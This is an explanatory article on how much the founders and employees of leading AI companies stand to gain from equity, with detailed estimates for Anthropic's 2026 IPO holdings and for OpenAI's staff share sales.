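# How much the founders and employees of leading AI companies personally stand to gain

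## What counts as a personal stake in an AI company, and how is it measured?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights that can turn into shares. Founders usually hold shares from the beginning. Several of these companies rose steeply in value between 2023 and the end of 2026, which made the people who work there wealthier. These people also help decide how fast the work goes and what governments and the public hear about its dangers, and a large personal holding might bias their judgment. Assessing whether it does requires knowing how large the holdings are. A single dollar figure is rarely enough, because "ten million dollars in AI stock" can describe cash the holder will receive next week or a promise that may never pay out.

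A person's *stake* is everything they hold, or that the company has promised them, whose value depends on that company's share price. It excludes salary and cash bonuses, as well as reputation and friendships at work, which may affect someone's judgment just as much but can't be calculated from a share price.

### How companies pay people in equity

A share is a part of a company's ownership. Young companies seldom give ordinary employees shares outright. They more often grant stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price set on the day of the grant, called the exercise price or strike price. Holloway's *Stock Options*, a guide to equity pay, explains that in the United States this price must match the shares' fair market value on that day for the employee to receive the option tax-free. Using such an option immediately would therefore bring in nothing, and the employee gains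 only if the shares rise in value.

Fortune (2025) gives a small example. An employee holds 100 options with an exercise price of $10, and the shares they cover have risen to $2,000 in total. She pays $1,000, receives shares worth $2,000 and is $1,000 better off. Had the shares fallen to $8 each, she would simply have kept her money, since nobody has to exercise an option, a point that Carta's *What are stock options?* stresses. Hence the formula:

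Value of options = number × (share price − exercise price), and never less than zero.

This is what the options would bring if their owner exercised them today. An option with years left to run is worth more, because the share price may still rise and the owner does not have to exercise if it falls. The difference is small for old options with a very low exercise price, but it can be most of the value of recent ones.

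A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise of a share, which the company delivers once certain conditions are met, usually time worked. The employee pays nothing for it, so the sum is simpler:

Value of RSUs = number × share price.

If the share price halves, an RSU still has half its value, where a recent option may have none at all. Companies tend to move from options to RSUs as they mature and their shares become expensive. (OpenAI for years used a form of its own, the profit participation unit or PPU, a right to a share of future profits.)

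Both kinds of grant normally *vest*, meaning the employee gradually comes to own them. Hyring's *Stock Options* describes the usual American schedule, which lasts four years and has a one-year "cliff", so nothing vests until the first anniversary. A quarter vests then, and the rest vests monthly over the next 36 months. Someone with 100,000 options who leaves after eleven months keeps none of them. After twelve months she has 25,000, and about 2,083 more vest each month after that. RSUs at private companies often have a second condition, such as a stock-market listing.

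Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash. They do not trade on an exchange, and the company can usually block a sale. From time to time, the company may arrange a tender offer, in which investors or the company itself buy shares from employees at a set price, commonly with a cap on how much each person can sell. An initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares to the public, creates a larger opportunity to sell. Even then, a lock-up agreement prevents insiders from selling, usually for 180 days, to keep their shares from flooding the market.

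Lock-up terms vary considerably. Anthropic's employees could begin selling vested stock when the company went public on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press noted in *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), but only in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) sets out the timetable from the prospectus, the document a company must give buyers of its shares. Staff, former staff and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day. Four more batches follow between 15 December and 2 February, and others through the rest of the year.

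### One employee, four measures

Harriet, a hypothetical engineer, works at a private AI company on a salary of $300,000. When she joined a little over four years ago, she received 100,000 options with an exercise price of $2, the share price at the time. All of them have vested. Six months ago, when the shares were at $50, the company gave her 10,000 RSUs. None of those have vested because she hasn't reached the one-year cliff. Outside the company, she has $700,000 in savings and the value of her home.

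Four measures describe her position:

- *Size of stake* is the market value of everything in it, vested and unvested.
- *Exposure* is the amount by which her wealth changes when the company's value changes by a given percentage, here 10%.
- *Concentration* is the share of her total wealth that sits in this one company.
- *What she can sell now* depends on vesting, lock-ups and whether a buyer exists.

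| | Shares at $50 | Shares at $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Old options: 100,000 × (price − $2) | $4.8 million | $9.8 million |
| New RSUs: 10,000 × price | $0.5 million | $1.0 million |
| Size of stake | $5.3 million | $10.8 million |
| Exposure to a 10% change | $550,000 | $1.1 million |
| Concentration | 88% | 94% |
| Can sell now, no tender offer open | $0 | $0 |
| Can sell in a tender offer capped at a fifth of vested holdings | $0.96 million | $1.96 million |

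A 10% fall in the company's value reduces the value of Harriet's stake by nearly two years' salary at the lower price and by more than three and a half years' salary at the higher one. On an ordinary day, however, she cannot sell any of that stake for cash.

Two people with stakes of the same size can differ greatly on the other measures. Suppose an investor on the company's board holds the same grants as Harriet but has $95 million elsewhere. The investor's stake and exposure equal hers, but the concentration is about 5%, and losing the whole stake would hardly change the investor's life. Or suppose an engineer at Google or Meta, whose shares trade every day, has $5.3 million of vested stock. That engineer could end the exposure by selling all of it in an afternoon, except during periods when company rules forbid trading. A report of "a $5.3 million stake" would describe all three people,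 though anyone assessing how money might affect their judgment would treat them very differently.

Harriet's two grants also show why the date someone joined often matters more than rank. Her options covered shares worth $200,000 when they were granted, and her later RSUs were worth $500,000. But a grant fixes a number of shares, and the options covered 100,000 shares at $2 each, while the RSUs covered only 10,000 at $50. When the price rises from $50 to $100, the options gain $5 million and the RSUs gain $500,000. People who join an enormous company can still receive enormous grants, but the growth in its share price has mostly happened before they arrive. In this example, the price had already risen 25-fold, from $2 to $50. For the RSUs to repeat that, it would have to reach $1,250, and if the imaginary company is worth $500 billion at $50 a share, it would then be worth $12.5 trillion.

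From today onward, both grants would roughly double in value if the share price doubled. A recent option would behave differently. A colleague with 10,000 options at an exercise price of $50 would gain nothing by exercising them today, but $500,000 by exercising them once the share price reached $100. If the price never rose above $50 again, the options would end up worthless.

### Why headline figures mislead

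Two days after Anthropic set its IPO price, EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculated a gross average of $43.9 million per employee. It correctly multiplied all outstanding options and RSUs, about 2.8 billion, by the $83 price and divided the result by roughly 5,300 employees. EconoTimes also warned that the average doesn't describe anyone's actual holding. A few large holdings can raise an average far above what most employees have. In an imaginary firm of ten people where one early employee has $91 million and the other nine have $1 million each, the average is $10 million but the median is $1 million. Anthropic's prospectus gives totals for the awards but no breakdown by person, so nobody can compute a median from it. The average also leaves out shares that staff already own outright, and it probably counts some options held by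 people who have left.

The same $232.5 billion includes both shares people already own and shares they may own later. None of the RSUs it counts, worth about $85 billion at $83 a share, had met their time-worked condition when trading began. The figure also doesn't subtract the cost of exercising the options, which EconoTimes put at about $5.2 billion in total. That deduction is small only because the average exercise price was $2.91, and it could be much of the total at a company with more recent options.

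Tax takes a larger share. Under the IRS's *Topic no. 427, Stock options*, an employee who exercises an ordinary option must count the value of the shares, less the price paid, as income that year. Incentive options usually create no ordinary income at exercise, though a separate minimum tax may apply, and the gain on sale is often taxed at the capital-gains rate. NASPP's *Tax Withholding and Reporting for Equity Awards* explains that RSUs, like ordinary options, get no preferential treatment. If Harriet's options are ordinary and we assume for simplicity that tax takes half, her $4.8 million becomes $2.4 million. Tax also explains why employees of private companies so often leave their options unexercised. Harriet's exposure is only partly a choice, because exercising all her options at $50 would take $200,000 for the shares and $2.4 million for the tax, in cash, for stock she could not then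 sell.

Two headlines can give different values for the whole company and both be correct, because they count different shares. The outstanding shares are those that exist today. A *fully diluted* valuation adds those that options, RSUs and convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) would create. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.49 trillion fully diluted, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, and about $1.11 trillion on the 13.4 billion outstanding shares that MarketWatch took from the prospectus. Earlier in the month, one morning's headlines gave valuations from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion for the same price range. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) traced the difference to share counts in *How to Read an AI Headline*.

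Share counts on reference pages can mislead even careful readers. On the first trading day, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* listed 7.58 billion shares, a price of $96 and a market value of $1.27 trillion. At that price, 7.58 billion shares are worth only $728 billion. The 5.64 billion shares of a second, non-voting class account for almost all of the difference.

If the number of shares a person holds is known, their stake is worth that number times the share price. If a report gives a percentage instead, it matters whether that is a percentage of outstanding or fully diluted shares. Someone with 0.01% of Anthropic's outstanding shares had about $111 million at the IPO price, but applying that 0.01% to the fully diluted valuation gives $149 million, which is a third too much. A percentage of the votes is an even less reliable guide to wealth. Anthropic's *Form S-1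 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that opened its IPO, describes a single special share that gives a company of the seven co-founders 50.1% of most shareholder votes but no claim on the money.

While a company is private, even the share price is open to dispute. Investors in start-ups mostly buy preferred shares, which carry guarantees that employees' common shares lack. The press then values every share at the price of the newest preferred ones. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) examines the payments company Square, which sold preferred shares at $15.46 each in October 2014. At that price, its 388 million shares of all kinds gave it a headline value of $6 billion. But Square had promised the buyers at least their money back if it was sold, and at least $18.56 a share in an IPO, ahead of other shareholders. Gornall and Strebulaev modelled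 what each class of share would receive in good and bad outcomes, and estimated the company's fair value at $2.2 billion.

Square's employees held options with an exercise price of $9.11 around that time. Many employees would value such an option by subtracting the exercise price from the latest headline price, which gives about $6.34, but the model's estimate was $2.85. When Square went public a year later at $9 a share, exercising the option would have earned nothing. In the published version of the study, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) found that common shares were overvalued by 56% on average across 135 American start-ups with reported valuations above $1 billion.

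The gap may not be that large at AI companies, because investors' guarantees matter when a company does badly and make little difference if it becomes worth several times what the investors paid. The official appraisals that private companies obtain for tax purposes, on the other hand, tend to be too low, according to Gornall and Strebulaev, because a low figure saves tax. An employee's common share is probably worth something between the appraisal and the headline price. In a normal IPO, preferred shares convert to common shares and the problem largely disappears, so in late 2026 it affects OpenAI's staff much more than Anthropic's.

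Reports on pay also create confusion between what a company grants in a year and what people have built up. The *stock-based compensation* line in a company's accounts records equity at its value when granted. Harriet's employer would have recorded at most $200,000 for her options, spread over the vesting period. They are now worth $4.8 million, but the accounts will never record the increase as pay. If a company's share price has collapsed, its accounts show more pay than the employees' equity turned out to be worth.

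A stake is *paper wealth* until the holder sells it, so any figure for its value also needs a date. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $88.30 the next day, a loss of $232,000 on 10,000 shares. The Information's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* recounts how shares in the chip maker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its IPO, and employees who held on to them lost money.

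### Which sources deserve the most trust

Securities filings are the first source to consult. An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement, and investors can sue the company and its directors over material errors. The risk of a lawsuit is a strong reason to get the numbers right, but no official has checked them. The front of Anthropic's Form S-1 carries the standard warning that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed on its accuracy. Anthropic's filing of 26 October also left the price and the number of shares blank, and only the final prospectus has them. Filings give individual holdings only for directors, top executives and the largest owners, with totals for everyone else.

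Sworn testimony ranks next, because a witness who lies about a holding risks prosecution and may face a hostile lawyer who has the documents. Testimony can also reveal a named person's stake in a company that has never filed anything. But witnesses answer only the questions they are asked, often from memory, and an answer may rest on a valuation that was already a year old when they testified.

Projections that a company shows to investors deserve more caution because they concern the future and are meant to raise money, although the law against fraud applies to them. A forecast of next year's stock-based compensation is decent evidence of what managers planned, but a poor guide to what any employee holds. Most projections become public through leaks, so outsiders also depend on reporters having read them correctly.

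Press reports from unnamed people vary in reliability more than any other kind of source. On 18 November Bloomberg's unnamed sources put Anthropic's IPO price at $83, and Anthropic (2026) announced the same price that evening. Such reports are more dependable about an agreed price, which many bankers know, than about plans. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* relied on people familiar with the process for two ideas still under discussion, sales by existing shareholders and longer lock-ups than usual. Readers could not have counted on either at the time, but both came true in some form. Existing holders sold 23.6 million shares in the offering, and some of the lock-ups last well beyond the customary 180 days.

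Outside models rank last because they depend on assumptions that the company has not confirmed, but they can still be useful. Square's headline price came from a real transaction and the $2.2 billion figure came from a model, but the model was the better guide to what an employee's options were worth. A model is also often the only way to get a figure for a typical employee. Most published numbers about individual wealth at AI companies combine different kinds of evidence, such as an audited share count, a market price and a guess about how the shares are spread among the staff. A number that depends on such a guess is only as reliable as the guess.

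## How much do Anthropic's founders and employees hold?

Seven people left OpenAI in January 2021 to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Outsiders could mostly only guess at their holdings until Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026. The statement gives a figure for each co-founder and totals for the staff. The company amended it three times before the final prospectus, and the 10 November amendment still gave a price range of $70 to $78, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*.

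### The share price since 2024

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic split its common shares ten for one, so earlier share prices must be divided by ten to compare them with recent ones. In the third quarter of 2024, funds run by Fidelity and ARK valued their Anthropic shares at about $30 each, or about $3 after adjusting for the split, according to Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024). This was the fund managers' estimate, not based on a sale, but it is a fair guide to what the company's equity seemed to be worth at the time.

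Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and reached about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In May 2026 the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which exceeded OpenAI's for the first time, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) noted. Investors in that round paid $589 a share, or $58.90 after the split.

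Anthropic's share price fell below $83 in the week after the IPO. It recovered to close at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The latest price in AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026) is the 3 December close of $121.04.

| Date | Price per share, adjusted for the split | Value of 100,000 shares |
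|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | about $3 | $0.3 million |
| May 2026, funding round | $58.90 | $5.9 million |
| 18 November 2026, IPO price | $83.00 | $8.3 million |
| 19 November, first close | $97.17 | $9.7 million |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | $7.4 million |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $10.6 million |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $12.1 million |

Someone who has held the same shares since the autumn of 2024 has therefore seen their value rise about fortyfold. The company's valuation is a less accurate guide to personal gains. Between May and the IPO, it rose 55%, from $965 billion to about $1.5 trillion, while the share price rose 41%. Most of the difference comes from new shares, which add to the company's valuation without making existing shares worth more.

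### The seven co-founders

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, took the co-founders' holdings as of 30 September 2026 from the filing's ownership table. The last two columns below show the value of those shares at the IPO price and at the closing price on 3 December.

| Co-founder | Role | Shares (millions) | At $58.90 | At $83 | At $121.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
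| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 244.2 | $14.4bn | $20.3bn | $29.6bn |
| Chris Olah | Interpretability research lead | 242.9 | $14.3bn | $20.2bn | $29.4bn |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 242.4 | $14.3bn | $20.1bn | $29.3bn |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 242.3 | $14.3bn | $20.1bn | $29.3bn |
| Daniela Amodei | President and board chair | 241.4 | $14.2bn | $20.0bn | $29.2bn |
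| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 240.6 | $14.2bn | $20.0bn | $29.1bn |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 231.8 | $13.7bn | $19.2bn | $28.1bn |

Anthropic's seven founders own similar amounts of the company, whereas founders' stakes often differ widely. The largest holding exceeds the smallest by 5%, or about $1 billion at the IPO price. Each founder owns about 1.4% of Anthropic, based on Lichtenberg's estimate of 16.9 billion fully diluted shares. He calculated that total from the 846.8 million shares that Anthropic put into a charitable fund, which the filing describes as 5% of the fully diluted total.

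Nearly all of this is stock that the co-founders already own, directly or through trusts. Each person's count also includes 2,185,400 options and 639,500 RSUs due to vest within 60 days, together little more than 1% of the holding. The table leaves out awards that vest later, so the full stakes may be somewhat larger. Daniela Amodei's figure includes about 264,500 options and RSUs that belong to her husband. Dario Amodei's excludes 4.6 million shares he has moved into donor-advised funds, which are accounts for money already committed to charity. He still votes those shares but no longer owns them.

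Bercea identifies the co-founders as the sellers of the 23.6 million existing shares in the IPO, which made up only 1.4% of their combined holding. At $83 a share, the sale brought in $1.96 billion before fees, an average of $280 million per co-founder. The table above doesn't deduct these shares or account for the co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity.

A co-founder with 240 million shares would gain or lose $2 billion from a 10% change in the IPO price, and $2.9 billion from a 10% change in the price of 3 December. The value of such a holding rose by more than $11 billion in less than two weeks, from the low in the week after the IPO to 3 December.

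Benjamin Mann has also been with Anthropic since the beginning, and people often call him a co-founder, but his stake is unknown. The filing leaves him out of its definition of "co-founders" because he does not belong to the company through which the other seven hold their special voting share. He is also missing from the ownership table, presumably because American rules require individual figures only for directors, the most senior executives, owners of more than 5% of a class of voting shares and anyone selling in the offering. His absence does not mean that he holds less than the other seven, since none of them comes close to owning 5% of the whole company either.

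Financial stakes in Anthropic do not match control over it. The co-founders' special share adds nothing to their financial stakes. The Class E shares that other employees receive add nothing to theirs either, and only let them vote on a few limited matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees Anthropic describes as "financially disinterested", has the power to appoint a majority of the board. The trustees are therefore supposed to have no stake in the company, while those who run it from day to day have very large ones.

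### What the staff hold in total

For everyone else, the filing offers only totals. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, gives them as around 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion awards of other kinds. At the IPO price they come to the following:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Options at the share price | 1.8 billion × $83 | $149.4 billion |
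| Less the cost of exercising them | 1.8 billion × $2.91 | −$5.2 billion |
| Other awards | 1.1 billion × $83 | $91.3 billion |
| Total | | $235.5 billion |
| For each of 5,300 employees | $235.5 billion ÷ 5,300 | $44.4 million |

At the closing price of 3 December the same calculation gives $346 billion, or $65 million each.

The exercise price also shows roughly when staff received their options. If the company had granted even a tenth of them at $58.90, the average would be at least $5.89. The actual average is $2.91, so employees must have received the great majority before the steepest part of the rise. Most of the options' value therefore comes from growth in the share price since the grant, and only a small part is pay that Anthropic decided on.

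This average includes all unvested RSUs and probably some options held by former employees. If former employees held a tenth of the awards, the average for current employees would drop to about $40 million. The total also includes the co-founders' own awards, but the awards listed in the ownership table are worth only about $1.6 billion.

The largest omission, by contrast, makes the count of awards understate employees' holdings, because an option becomes an ordinary share when exercised and drops out of the count. Two of the published sale rules allow a rough estimate of how many such shares exist. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* that non-founder staff could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day. Bercea puts that day's limit at 315 million shares for current and former staff and non-founder directors together. If both describe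 the same limit, the group held about 3.15 billion shares.

The options and RSUs account for about 2.8 billion of that, by the count EconoTimes used. The remaining 350 million or so would be shares that people already owned, worth $29 billion at the IPO price. But the 10% may apply only to stock that people could in principle sell, which would exclude unvested RSUs. In that case, the group must have owned at least 1.4 billion shares outright, worth about $114 billion. Even the lower figure would more than offset a tenth of the awards belonging to former staff, although former staff own some of these shares too. The $44 million average is therefore more likely to understate than overstate what staff hold in total.

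### Why the published totals disagree

News reports in the week of the IPO put the wealth of Anthropic's people at between $232 billion and $433 billion. The figures differ mostly because of their dates and whether they include the co-founders. The table below recalculates each figure from 2.8 billion awards and the 1.66 billion shares the co-founders still held after their sale, without deducting the cost of exercising options.

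| Published total | Whose holdings | Share price | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $232 billion | Staff awards | $83.00 | $232 billion |
| More than $270 billion | Staff awards | $97.17 | $272 billion |
| $433 billion | Staff awards and the seven co-founders | $97.17 | $434 billion |
| $350 billion | Staff awards and the seven co-founders | about $88 | $393 billion |

The $232 billion in the first row is higher than it would be if the cost of exercising the options were subtracted, and lower than it would be if it included as many awards as the $235.5 billion calculated above. The two totals are close only because these differences partly cancel.

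The $350 billion estimate for Anthropic's staff and co-founders in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) is wrong. Fore valued their holdings at $433 billion at a price of $97.17, then lowered the total to about $350 billion because the price had slipped to around $88. A 9% fall in the price should lower the total by 9%, to about $393 billion. A total of $350 billion would require a price of about $78. The figure doesn't match the staff's awards alone either, which were worth $246 billion at $88.

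The holdings of Anthropic's staff and co-founders gained about $63 billion on the first day of trading, between the IPO price and the first close. The same article's headline, that staff gained $430 billion "overnight", is therefore also wrong. The $433 billion was the total value of what staff and co-founders held at the end of that day. The same holdings were already worth about $263 billion at the price investors had paid in May, so roughly $170 billion of the total was new since then.

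Reports on the value of the whole company were just as confusing. The shares fell about 16% on the first day, from a high of $115.10 to $97.17 at the close. Cameron's figures imply a fall of more than a third, because he wrote that the valuation briefly passed $2 trillion before it "cooled to $1.27 trillion by the close". The two figures use different share counts. The $2 trillion matches the high price multiplied by the 18.14 billion fully diluted shares that Bercea derives from the final prospectus, while the $1.27 trillion is close to the closing price multiplied by 13.22 billion outstanding shares. The valuation fell from $2.09 trillion to $1.76 trillion on the fully diluted count, and from $1.52 trillion to $1.28 trillion on the outstanding count.

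There are two figures even for the number of outstanding shares, 13.22 billion and the 13.4 billion that MarketWatch used. The difference is about the size of the 147 million extra shares that the banks running the IPO bought under an option, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the offering closed. At the 3 December share price, Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion based on outstanding shares and $2.2 trillion fully diluted.

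### How the money is spread among the staff

The prospectus doesn't show how wealth is distributed among employees, but the private-markets investing firm Hill has estimated that 598 employees other than the co-founders held at least $100 million at the IPO price. Cameron reports that Hill counted up to 2,800 people above $10 million, and adds that nearly every employee had passed $1 million. Firoz (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires*, puts the number of millionaires at about 5,100.

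Reuters and CNN first reported these counts, and other outlets repeated them. Cameron calls them model-based, but neither he nor Fore explains what Hill put into the model. Hill may have used actual offers to employees or assumed a typical grant for each rank and year of joining. CNBC's separate figure of at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more is consistent with Hill's 598, but the difference suggests how much such counts depend on judgment.

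To have $100 million at $83 a share, a person needs about 1.2 million shares, which were worth about $3.6 million in the autumn of 2024. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of that year, so if all of Hill's 598 had joined by then, they would make up nearly two-thirds of the staff. A holding that large is believable for people who joined early, when the shares cost even less, and for senior researchers with exceptional offers. It seems high for two-thirds of a staff that included recruits from the last months of 2024 and people in lower-paid jobs.

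The estimate for $10 million is easier to accept. A stake worth that much at the IPO requires about 120,000 shares, which were worth $363,000 in the autumn of 2024. Many engineers at large technology companies receive more than that in a four-year grant. But someone who joined after the May 2026 funding round would have needed a grant of about $7.1 million to have $10 million at the IPO.

The claim that almost everyone at Anthropic is a millionaire depends on the newest staff. The company grew from about 940 people to about 5,300 in 21 months, so more than four-fifths of its employees have joined since the end of 2024. Someone whose grant was priced at $58.90 a share needed a grant worth about $710,000 to have $1 million at the IPO. For 5,100 of 5,300 employees to pass that mark, recruits in nearly every kind of job must have had grants of roughly that size. Hill must also have counted unvested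 awards, so someone who joined in the summer of 2026 may count as a millionaire without yet owning any shares.

If Hill's counts are about right, they describe an ordinary employee's position much better than the average does. With 2,800 of 5,300 people above $10 million, the median would be slightly more than $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. The median could be lower, because Hill's figure is "up to 2,800" and may include people who have left. For the median employee, a 10% change in the share price would mean a gain or loss of about $1 million.

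Most of the money would then belong to a small group. If employees holding between $10 million and $100 million have $30 million on average, and those holding between $1 million and $10 million have $3 million, these two groups would hold about $73 billion of the $232 billion. The 598 employees at the top, 11% of the staff, would hold the remaining $159 billion, an average of about $267 million each and more than two-thirds of the equity. The $30 million and $3 million averages are guesses, but moderate changes to them would still leave the top group with most of the total.

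All of these counts use the IPO price. At $121.04, anyone who had $69 million on 18 November has passed $100 million.

### When they may sell

Anthropic divided its existing shareholders into two groups with different lock-ups, and Bercea sets out the dates. Directors, officers and staff other than the co-founders are mostly in the first group, whose restrictions last for up to 180 days. The co-founders are in the second, along with certain investors who own more than 0.5% of the fully diluted shares, and their restrictions last for up to 365 days. In both groups, some shares become free earlier:

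| Date | Shares released | Whose shares |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | up to 315 million | Current and former staff, non-founder directors |
| 15 December 2026 and 5 January 2027 | up to 303 million each time | Existing holders |
| 19 January and 2 February 2027 | up to 353 million each time | Both groups |
| After the annual results for 2026 | up to 1.7 billion | Existing holders, including staff |
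| After the first-quarter results, by 17 May 2027 | up to 3.0 billion, some of it in earlier steps | Includes the rest of the 180-day group |
| After the third-quarter results, by 18 November 2027 | the remainder | Includes most of the co-founders' shares |

Non-founder employees could sell 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after the annual results. An employee with $10 million of vested shares at the IPO price could have raised $1 million before tax on 19 November, and can sell a further $3.5 million of shares after the results. The lock-up on the rest ends by mid-May. A co-founder must keep most of a holding worth $20 billion or more for up to a year after the IPO, whatever happens to the price. These figures do not account for any shares that staff sold earlier, for example in the 2026 tender offer.

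Staff may still face limits on selling after a lock-up ends. Public companies usually allow employees who know unpublished facts about the business to trade only during certain periods. At an AI company this could apply to much of the workforce, because knowing what an unreleased model can do may be enough to predict a move in the share price. Before the IPO, Anthropic was considering preset trading plans for all its staff, according to *Anthropic may mandate employee stock sale plans post IPO*. Under such a plan, employees decide in advance how much to sell and when, and the sales follow that schedule. It is unclear whether the company adopted the idea. If it did, employees worried about a new model could not quickly sell before the public heard of the problem, and would have less reason to keep quiet about it until they had sold.

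### People joining now

New employees receive far fewer shares in a grant of the same dollar value than those who joined two years ago. A $1 million grant in the autumn of 2024 covered about 330,000 of today's shares, now worth $40 million. At the 3 December price, a $1 million grant covers about 8,300 shares. Anthropic would have to reach a fully diluted value of about $88 trillion for the new grant to grow as much as the earlier one.

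A new recruit's pay package is harder to establish. California requires employers to publish salary ranges in job advertisements but not equity, which is likely to be the larger part of the pay for many technical jobs at Anthropic. The outstanding RSUs give a rough indication, because companies tend to use RSUs for their later grants. There were about one billion at the IPO, or some 193,000 for each of 5,300 people, worth $11 million at the price of the May funding round and $16 million at the IPO price. Like the overall average, this is probably far above what a typical recruit receives, because it includes large awards to senior staff and to people the company especially wanted to keep.

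## How much do OpenAI's founders and employees hold?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private and has never had to publish a list of its owners. Most of what outsiders know comes from share sales it arranged for staff, figures it showed investors, and testimony its leaders gave in a lawsuit in spring 2026. Staff seem to hold shares comparable in value to those held by Anthropic's staff, but they can sell them only when OpenAI arranges a sale.

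### From profit units to shares

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no owners and so cannot pay anyone in shares. In 2019 it launched a for-profit arm that could take money from investors. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, later investors had lower limits, and any profit above the limits would go to the nonprofit. Employees of the for-profit arm received profit participation units, or PPUs, which The Information describes as "essentially, rights to future OpenAI profits".

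The limit made a PPU worth less than a share if the company did extremely well. Suppose an employee received units worth $1 million, with a limit of ten times that value. If the company's value then grew a hundredfold, shares would have brought her $100 million, but her units would stop at $10 million and the nonprofit would get the rest. Once she neared the limit, she would have little to gain from further growth. OpenAI did not publish the limits on employees' units, so outsiders can't tell how many employees came close to theirs.

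OpenAI was losing money and had no profits to share out, so the price of a unit depended on what investors would pay for it. In December 2024 the Japanese investment group SoftBank offered staff $210 a unit, according to Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*. That matched the $157 billion valuation at which OpenAI had raised money two months before, and the two figures together imply about 750 million units. (Goldman calls them restricted stock units, probably as a loose name for PPUs.)

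In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares that must also weigh a stated public purpose. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and kept control (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). OpenAI converted employees' units into shares and removed the limits on returns. Anyone whose units had been close to a limit could now gain from every further rise in the company's value, so the change may have increased some people's exposure without giving them a larger stake.

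Elon Musk sued to have the change undone, but a jury rejected his lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started the rival company xAI.

### What employees have sold

Since 2023 OpenAI's staff have had at least six chances to sell:

| Date | Valuation | Amount | Buyer | Limit per person |
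|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $27bn | unknown | Outside investors | unknown |
| Early 2024 | $80bn or more | unknown | Investors led by Thrive Capital | unknown |
| December 2024 | $157bn ($210 a unit) | up to $1.6bn | SoftBank | $10m |
| Mid-2025 | $300bn | $1bn | SoftBank | unknown |
| October 2025 | $500bn | $6.6bn | Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer and others | $30m |
| August 2026 | $852bn | about $7bn | OpenAI | unknown |

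The December 2024 sale was open only to people who had received their units more than two years earlier. About 400 current and former employees qualified, at a company with more than 2,000 staff. Goldman's source put the stock they could sell at $2 billion, an average of $5 million each, so at most 200 of them could have had the full $10 million to sell. Current employees had priority if SoftBank received more offers than it wanted, but former staff could count on selling at least the first $2 million of their holdings. OpenAI had dropped harsher terms for former staff that summer after criticism.

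People at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, may also have made money from the same sale. Goldman noted that Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark seemed to qualify if they still held OpenAI equity. Anthropic declined to comment on whether any of its employees took part.

*OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) described the plan for the next large sale while talks were still at an early stage. Only people who had spent at least two years at the company could sell, which excluded investors. In October 2025, more than 600 people sold a total of $6.6 billion of stock, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each.

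The average sale was therefore just under $11 million. The 75 people at the limit sold $2.25 billion, about a third of the total. The other 525 or so sold about $4.35 billion, an average of $8.3 million each.

These figures are consistent with a median anywhere from almost zero to about $19 million. If the 225 largest sellers below the limit took nearly all of the remaining $4.35 billion, they would have received about $19 million each, leaving the bottom half, and so the median, with almost nothing. If slightly more than 225 people split the money evenly, the median would be about $19 million. Narrowing the range would require a list of individual sales or the number of sellers in each range of amounts.

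Even a complete list of sales would not show how much stock people hold, because a seller may have sold everything or only a small part. The 75 people who sold the $30 million limit each had at least that much vested stock when OpenAI was worth two-fifths of its latest valuation, and some may have kept ten times what they sold.

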